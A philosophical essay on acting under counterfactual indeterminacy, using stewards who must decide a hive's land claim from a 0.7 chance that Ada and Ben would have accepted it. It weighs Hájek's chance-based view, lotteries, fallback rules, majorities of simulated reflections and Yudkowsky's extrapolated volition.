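Suppose the stewards know everything there is to know about how Ada and Ben would have reflected on the hive. The reflection had a 0.7 chance of ending in "yes" and a 0.3 chance of ending in "no", and there is no fact about which way it would have ended. The stewards still have to act, because the hive is waiting at the border and another ten years of debate would leave it about as badly off as a refusal.

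### Comparing an act with its alternatives

People face a similar problem whenever they judge what they did by what they could have done instead. According to objective consequentialism, the right act is the one with the best consequences. In *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, Hájek (2024) imagines someone who helps an old lady across the street instead of going to the pub. The visit to the pub never happened, so it has no consequences to compare. On this theory, then, helping her was right only if going to the pub *would* have had worse consequences, which is a counterfactual about the whole of later history.

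Hájek doubts that such counterfactuals are true. Even a trivial act can slightly delay a conception, so that a different child is born and later has different children. Perhaps entering the pub 17 milliseconds after a given second would have led to a history full of Buddhas and Einsteins, and entering at 18 milliseconds to one full of Hitlers and Stalins. The supposition that you went to the pub is compatible with either time. Hájek thinks both claims about which history would have followed are false, while Stalnaker would call them indeterminate. On both views, it isn't true that helping the old lady was better than going to the pub.

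Even if there were a fact for each millisecond and God revealed them all, nobody could use this information, because nobody can choose to arrive at 17 milliseconds rather than 18. Hájek calls this problem clumsiness. Any description precise enough to fix what would follow describes an act nobody can choose. Most other moral theories have a milder version of the problem, since they also give some weight to consequences. For example, someone who thinks we should keep promises unless the results would be disastrous has to compare the results of keeping a promise and breaking it.

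Hájek argues that it isn't enough to consider only consequences that are close at hand and roughly described, such as an enjoyable hour at the pub. His example is a psychopath who could connect a doomsday device to a fair coin, so that billions of people die if it lands heads. It isn't true that they would die if he did this, because the coin might land tails. A theory that counts only what would happen could still count the risk he imposes as bad, but it would leave out the deaths, which are much worse.

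Hájek proposes to value an act by the average value of its possible consequences, weighted by how likely each is given the act. These chances exist even if nobody performs the act, and a difference of milliseconds in timing affects them much less than it affects the consequences. He compares this to dropping balls from the top of a board studded with pegs. Nobody can predict where one ball will land, but moving the release point to the left moves the whole heap to the left. He thinks we can similarly be almost certain that giving to Oxfam has a better average result than going on a killing spree. This is convincing for such different acts, but Hájek admits that many cases are harder.

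The average also doesn't quite answer the original question. In decision theory, an option's actual value is the value of the outcome that would result from choosing it. Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, note that without conditional excluded middle, an option nobody chose might not have an actual value. They consider replacing it with a chance-weighted average, but find it unclear whether the average could play the same role in explaining why a choice is rational.

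In *Obligation and Regret When There is No Fact of the Matter*, Caspar Hare (2011) argues that what an omniscient well-wisher would want you to do can differ from what you have most reason to do, although the two are usually the same. Hájek quotes Hare's example of a wheel with alternating red and black sectors, where the colour you get depends on exactly how hard you spin. If you don't spin, there is no fact about which colour you would have got, because "if you had spun the wheel" doesn't specify the force.

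The wheel shows how the two questions might have different answers. Suppose you can either take £60 or spin and win £100 on red and nothing on black. You spin and win. A well-wisher who knew everything that actually happens would have wanted you to spin. But nothing about spinning favoured red, so you arguably had more reason to take the £60. In the stewards' case there is no spin, and so no result for a well-wisher to know. The stewards can only be judged by how well they responded to the reasons they had. They can still regret responding badly because, as Khoo (2022) argues in *No fact of the middle*, regret can be fitting without any such hidden result.

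### Has the hive lost anything?

If the stewards turn the hive away, its members may say this harmed them by depriving them of a region. On a popular account, an event harms someone to the extent that they would have been better off without it. Pitcovski and Peet (2022), in *Counterfactuals, Indeterminacy, and Value*, apply this account to Ruth, who plans to toss a coin at the next junction and turn right on heads or left on tails. Unknown to her, she would probably find treasure on the right, and a gang would probably enslave her on the left. She dies before she reaches the junction. If the rest of her life would have been worth 5 with the treasure and −5 in slavery, it is indeterminate whether her death was a loss of 5 or a gain of 5.

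Pitcovski and Peet think this is the right result for Ruth, and it seems right for the hive too. It is indeterminate whether the stewards have deprived the hive of anything Ada and Ben would have given it. But if the laws of nature involve chance, the account seems to make almost every harm indeterminate. Suppose someone dies at twenty. In three of the closest worlds where she lives, the rest of her life is worth 2, 4 and 6. In a fourth, a freak event damages her brain and leaves her in constant agony, so the rest of her life is worth −10. Her death is then somewhere between a loss of 6 and a gain of 10, and we can't say it definitely harmed her.

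Several replies to Hájek's scepticism would allow us to ignore the freak world. Pitcovski and Peet object that freak events do happen. In December 2020 South Africa's national lottery drew the numbers 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10, and twenty people had chosen them. In their main example, a person's life is heading for a total value of −100 when a process begins that would raise it to 150. Some event stops the process, but by a fluke that couldn't have happened without that event, the person gains 300, which brings the total to 200.

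The event benefited this person by 50, since they would otherwise have reached 150. If it hadn't happened, we would measure the benefit of its absence by comparing 150 with the −100 that would have followed the event, ignoring flukes. Its absence would therefore have been a benefit of 250, which is more than the event's own benefit, although the person is better off with the event. Anyone who always chose the "more beneficial" option would sometimes choose the worse one. Pitcovski and Peet would rather give up this account of harm, though they know of no other that explains why death is bad for the person who dies.

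A better complaint for the hive is that the stewards ignored a 0.7 chance in its favour, which is true whether or not the hive would have received the region.

### Why this is not an ordinary gamble

People often decide without knowing what will happen, by considering how good each outcome would be and how likely it is. This method can't be applied directly to indeterminacy, as Williams (2014) shows in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy* with an example taken from van Inwagen. A man, Alpha, is about to enter a machine called the Cabinet, and someone, Omega, will come out. Alpha cares only about himself. He can invest some money now, which will make Omega rich, or spend it on a party.

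| | If Omega is Alpha | If Omega is someone else |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha invests | 100 | −100 |
| Alpha has the party | 10 | −90 |

In one version, the machine gives Alpha a 50 per cent chance of surviving unharmed and otherwise replaces him with somebody else. The average result is 0 if he invests and −40 if he has the party, so he should invest. In the other version, the machine is certain to change him so much that it is indeterminate whether Omega is still Alpha. The four outcomes are worth the same as before, but the columns no longer have probabilities, so Alpha can't calculate an average.

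The stewards are better off than Alpha because they have a figure for the chances. A gambler who follows the odds can expect to be right more often, but the stewards can't defend following the chances on that ground because, as with the patients who had no settled answer, there is nothing to be right about. They need another reason, such as that the chances reflect the characters of the people who wrote the clause.

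Williams has a different response for cases like Alpha's. If Alpha always refused to invest in such cases, however much Omega stood to gain, he would be treating indeterminate survival as if it were death. If he always invested, he would be treating it as if it were ordinary survival. Williams proposes that people settle the matter at random, and adds that the choice then constrains their later decisions. The stewards could draw lots over the hive and then treat the next hive the same way. But Pitcovski and Peet point out that this rule could occasionally permit someone to act as if torturing a person to death did that person no harm. It could also turn away the settlers, if the draw picked the reflection in which Ada has a stroke. So the stewards would need to restrict the rule to cases in which neither answer is close to certain.

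### A fallback rule

A more cautious remedy is to act on a conclusion only if every admissible way of reflecting leads to it, and to use a fallback rule otherwise. The hive doesn't pass this test at 0.7, so the fallback would decide. The agreement's fallback might be that land stays with the stewards, or that they should admit anyone who may be a person.

Williams (2017), in *Indeterminate Oughts*, describes how promises and contracts create the need for rules about borderline cases. If a contract requires someone to install a water main "safely", the vagueness of that word sometimes makes it unclear whether they have done their duty. In another case, you remember exactly what you said to Mary at a party, but your words were ambiguous and you were somewhat drunk, so it is indeterminate whether you promised to vote for her. More information about the party won't help. A moral code could add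 a rule that borderline promises lapse automatically. You would then know how to vote, even though it would still be indeterminate whether you had promised.

A fallback rule works in the same way. Ada and Ben could have written one into the clause, which would give it the same authority as the rest of the agreement. Otherwise the stewards must supply one, and their choice will decide every hard case in advance. A neutral rule is hard to find. Williams mentions the idea that if it would be wrong to do something, it is also wrong to risk doing it, and one might extend this to cases where it is indeterminate whether one is doing it. The hive could then argue that the stewards mustn't risk denying a person their land, but whoever would otherwise receive the region could argue that the stewards mustn't risk giving away someone else's land.

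The word "every" also causes trouble, because the settlers fail the test too if we include reflection interrupted by a stroke. The stewards could say that such interruptions don't count as reflection, or they could require only that a conclusion have, say, a 0.95 chance. But with that cutoff, newcomers with a chance of 0.951 get the region, while newcomers with a chance of 0.949 may get nothing. And, as with the steps of a single reflection, several conclusions that each pass the cutoff may be unlikely to all hold at once.

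### Seventy parts to thirty

The stewards could avoid a cutoff by giving 70 per cent of the region to the hive and the rest to whoever would have received it otherwise. Neither side would lose everything because of reflection that never took place, and a small change in the chance would change the division only slightly.

But no course of reflection supports this result. We are supposing that Ada and Ben's reflection would have ended either in "yes", in which case the hive's members are persons and the region is theirs, or in "no", in which case they aren't persons and the region isn't theirs. It is hard to see why they should get seven-tenths of what persons get. A share may also be worth much less than its size suggests. For example, if the only spring is in the smaller part, the hive will have most of the land but no water.

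A lottery with a 0.7 chance of "yes" would always give a result that some course of reflection supports. It gives the hive 70 per cent of the region on average, as the division does. But if the hive needs at least 80 per cent of the land to survive, the division leaves it too little, while the lottery gives it a 0.7 chance of enough. A hive that could live on half the land would probably prefer the division. Williams also resists compromise, though in his theory a random choice is how a person decides when the facts do not settle the question.

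Both methods require an exact number. If the stewards know only that the chance lies between 0.6 and 0.8, what happens to a fifth of the region depends on a number they don't have. If no exact number exists, they will have to invent one.

### Which answer was likelier?

The stewards don't need an exact figure to say that "yes" was the more likely answer, since any chance between 0.6 and 0.8 favours it. In *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, Hájek points out that saying only that one chance is greater than another commits us to less, and that such comparisons are more stable. This fits his account of counterfactuals, which uses conditional chances instead of the most similar worlds and which he defended again in 2025. The stewards would admit the hive and record that Ada and Ben were more likely to have accepted it than to have refused it, but not that they would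 have accepted it.

This seems the most natural remedy so far, because it is still about Ada and Ben and its question can have an answer. The stewards must still decide that "likelier" is good enough. At a probability of 0.51, the hive would get the whole region even though the pair barely leaned towards it.

The answer can also depend on when we measure the chance. Suppose that Ada and Ben had a 0.9 chance of saying yes if they heard from the trader over dinner and a 0.4 chance if they read the letter. On the day they signed, there was a 0.6 chance that the trader would reach them first, and otherwise the letter would. The overall chance of "yes" was then

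0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.7.

A week later a storm sank the trader's ship. Only the letter could then have reached them, so the chance of a "yes" was 0.4 and "no" was more likely. Bradley (2021), in *Probabilities of Counterfactuals*, ties the probability of a counterfactual to the expectations of a faultless expert who knows as much about the world as anyone could at the time. Such an expert would have said 0.7 on the day of the signing and 0.4 after the storm. Both figures are correct, and the clause doesn't specify which day to use.

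We also can't be sure that the relevant chances always exist. Hájek assumes that enough of them do for his purposes. In support, he notes that the chance of one thing given another can be well defined even when the other thing has no defined chance of its own. For example, there may be no defined chance that you freely decide to go to the pub, but if you do go, a fair coin still has a 50 per cent chance of landing heads. Similarly, there may be a definite chance that Ada and Ben say yes given the dinner, and another given the letter.

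But these two figures don't settle which answer was likelier. We combined them using the 0.6 chance that the trader would arrive first. If there was no such chance, we have no way to weight the 0.9 for the dinner and the 0.4 for the letter. "Yes" is likelier on the dinner route and "no" on the letter route. The stewards would get a clear answer only if both figures were on the same side of 0.5, as they surely would be for the settlers. If Buchak is right that free choices may lack chances altogether, the stewards might not have even these figures.

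### A hundred and one reflections

Suppose the stewards ask what most of a large number of reflections would have concluded. They imagine Ada and Ben reflecting 101 separate times, each time from the same start and with no memory of the others. With an odd number, there can't be a tie. If each reflection has a chance *p* of ending in "yes", the chance that at least 51 do is

Σ<sub>k = 51 to 101</sub> C(101, k) × p<sup>k</sup> × (1 − p)<sup>101 − k</sup>,

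where C(101, k) is the number of ways of choosing which *k* of the 101 reflections end in "yes". When *p* is 0.7, we would expect about 71, and there are only about 13 chances in a million that fewer than 51 do.

| Chance that one reflection ends in "yes" | Chance that most of 101 do |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.51 | 0.58 |
| 0.55 | 0.84 |
| 0.6 | 0.98 |
| 0.7 | Above 0.9999 |

This lets the stewards use the word "would" again. "If Ada and Ben had reflected 101 times, most of the reflections would have ended in 'yes'" has a conditional chance so close to 1 that Leitgeb would call it true and Hájek would call it approximately true. But it is about 101 reflections, and the clause mentions only one. It gives the hive no better claim than saying that "yes" was the likelier result of a single reflection, since that higher chance is the only reason the majority is almost certain.

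With enough reflections, even a very weak lean can look decisive. If each reflection has a 0.51 chance of ending in "yes", the majority of 101 reflections is still not much more predictable than a coin toss. With about 35,000 reflections, the chance of a "yes" majority rises to 0.9999, though each reflection is still almost as likely to end in "no". If each reflection's chance of "yes" is exactly 0.5, adding reflections doesn't make either answer more likely to win than the other. The stewards should report the size of the majority as well as the winner, because the size would show how weak the lean is.

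The calculation also assumes that the reflections are independent. Suppose instead that Ada and Ben hear the news in the same way all 101 times, with a 0.6 chance that it is at the dinner and a 0.4 chance that it is by the letter. A majority for "yes" is nearly certain if it is the dinner, but has only about a 2 per cent chance if it is the letter. The overall chance of a majority for "yes" is then 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.02, or about 0.61. A single reflection has a 0.7 chance of "yes", so adding a hundred more makes the result harder to predict. The stewards would have to decide what may vary between reflections, and their decision could determine whether the majority settles the question.

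### Spread, muddle and a parliament of selves

Eliezer Yudkowsky faced the same problem in 2004, when he proposed that an advanced AI should act on humanity's coherent extrapolated volition. In the definition that Muehlhauser and Williamson quote, this is "our wish if we knew more, thought faster" and had grown up further together. Yudkowsky restricted the proposal to cases "where the extrapolation converges rather than diverges" and people's wishes support each other, rather than assuming that every question would have a single answer.

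He used "spread" for cases where the extrapolation could end in several ways, as when someone might have a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. He used "muddle" for wishes that conflict with themselves, as when someone would reject the banana if they got it and complain if they didn't. Ada and Ben's 0.7 chance is a case of spread. It would be muddle if they would have regretted admitting the hive as soon as it moved in, and regretted refusing it as soon as it left.

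Yudkowsky used "spread" to mean unpredictability, whether it came from real randomness, unknown facts, or a calculation too long to carry out. An AI deciding whether to hold back may not need to distinguish these sources. The stewards do, because they could search for an unknown fact or wait for a faster computer, but neither would help with real randomness.

His proposal is close to the first remedy. It calls for action where people agree and inaction elsewhere, and he wanted dissent to block an action more easily than agreement could bring one about. Inaction is also a fallback rule, and it suits people who are content with things as they are, since it would leave the hive at the border.

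When several people are involved, someone also has to choose when to combine their preferences. Muehlhauser and Williamson mention a version by Tarleton in which each person's preferences are extrapolated separately, and the resulting people then negotiate. Yudkowsky's phrase about growing up together suggests that people might influence each other as they reflect. The clause doesn't specify whether Ada and Ben reflect alone or together. If they reflected alone, they could each become more certain of opposite views and then have to bargain. If they talked throughout, one might persuade the other.

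Muehlhauser and Williamson's parliament of selves, based on an idea of Nick Bostrom's, would combine different versions of one person by having them vote. It avoids Sobel's objections about amnesia because each member lives only one life and never has to forget it.

The members could trade as well as vote, so the result might differ from a simple majority vote. Suppose 71 of Ada's 101 selves mildly favour admitting the hive, while the other 30 care more about keeping it out than about anything else. The 30 could offer to support the majority on every other question in return for enough votes to refuse the hive. Trading takes account of how much the selves care, but the hive might then lose the region because of an unrelated bargain about fishing rights. The clause is also about who counts as a person, which doesn't seem like something to settle by a trade.

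Muehlhauser and Williamson acknowledge that someone must choose the members. If most of the lives Ada could have led would have driven her mad, a random selection would consist mostly of mad selves. If the stewards exclude selves they consider mad, they will need a way to tell madness from an unfamiliar opinion about hives. The 101 simulations created to find out who is a person might also, if accurate, be moral agents to whom the stewards had obligations.

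### Writing out the whole reflection

Yudkowsky wrote in a comment on the essay that ideas like the parliament appealed to him because he wanted a procedure definite enough for a machine to carry out or approximate, not a final theory of what is good. He compared this to writing a chess program. Telling the programmer that a good move is wise and well-informed doesn't help. But if we define a good move by whether it leads to a position that a certain calculation recognizes as a win, that settles which moves are best, even if no computer is fast enough to find them all. He hoped to do something similar for human decisions by building an accurate model of how a person decides, replacing the person's mistaken beliefs with better ones, and running the model again.

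The stewards could apply this to the clause by specifying the exact records of Ada's and Ben's brains, the twelve reports and their order, the length of each evening's discussion, the rules for simulating what happens next, and when to stop. If the simulation used random numbers, they would also specify the seed, the number from which the computer generates them. There would then be a fact about whether the program prints "yes" or "no", just as there is a fact about the billionth digit of π. The answer wouldn't depend on similarity between worlds, and it would exist even if nobody ran the program.

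The specification has to include everything that could affect the result. Hájek similarly argues that even a perfect description of your visit to the pub doesn't fix the rest of history, because you are only a small part of the world. The stewards can't include the whole world, so they would have to put the simulated pair in a sealed room, where no trader calls and nobody falls ill. This makes the result definite, but it also makes the reflection less like any that Ada and Ben would have carried out, since they did most of their thinking on walks and in letters to friends.

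The program also wouldn't show that its output is what the pair would have concluded. The stewards would need a reason to think they chose the right model, and people can disagree about the model just as they disagreed about the clause. Yudkowsky expected this to be the difficult part. An accurate model of how someone decides would be very messy, and he thought it might not give coherent advice even if it were given unlimited knowledge or run further forward.

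If the chance of "yes" is 0.7, about three in ten seeds give "no", so a steward who could try a few seeds before choosing one could get either answer. To prevent this, the stewards might pick the seed in a public draw before anyone runs the program. They would then be holding a lottery with a 0.7 chance of "yes", which they could also do by drawing one of ten slips of paper, seven of them marked "yes".

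Running 101 seeds and following the majority would make the choice of seeds almost irrelevant, but the result would still depend on the rest of the specification. The majority will almost certainly say yes if the trader tells the story over dinner, but there is about a 98 per cent chance that it will say no if the pair read the letter. So the steward who writes that line of the program will in effect decide whether the hive gets the region.
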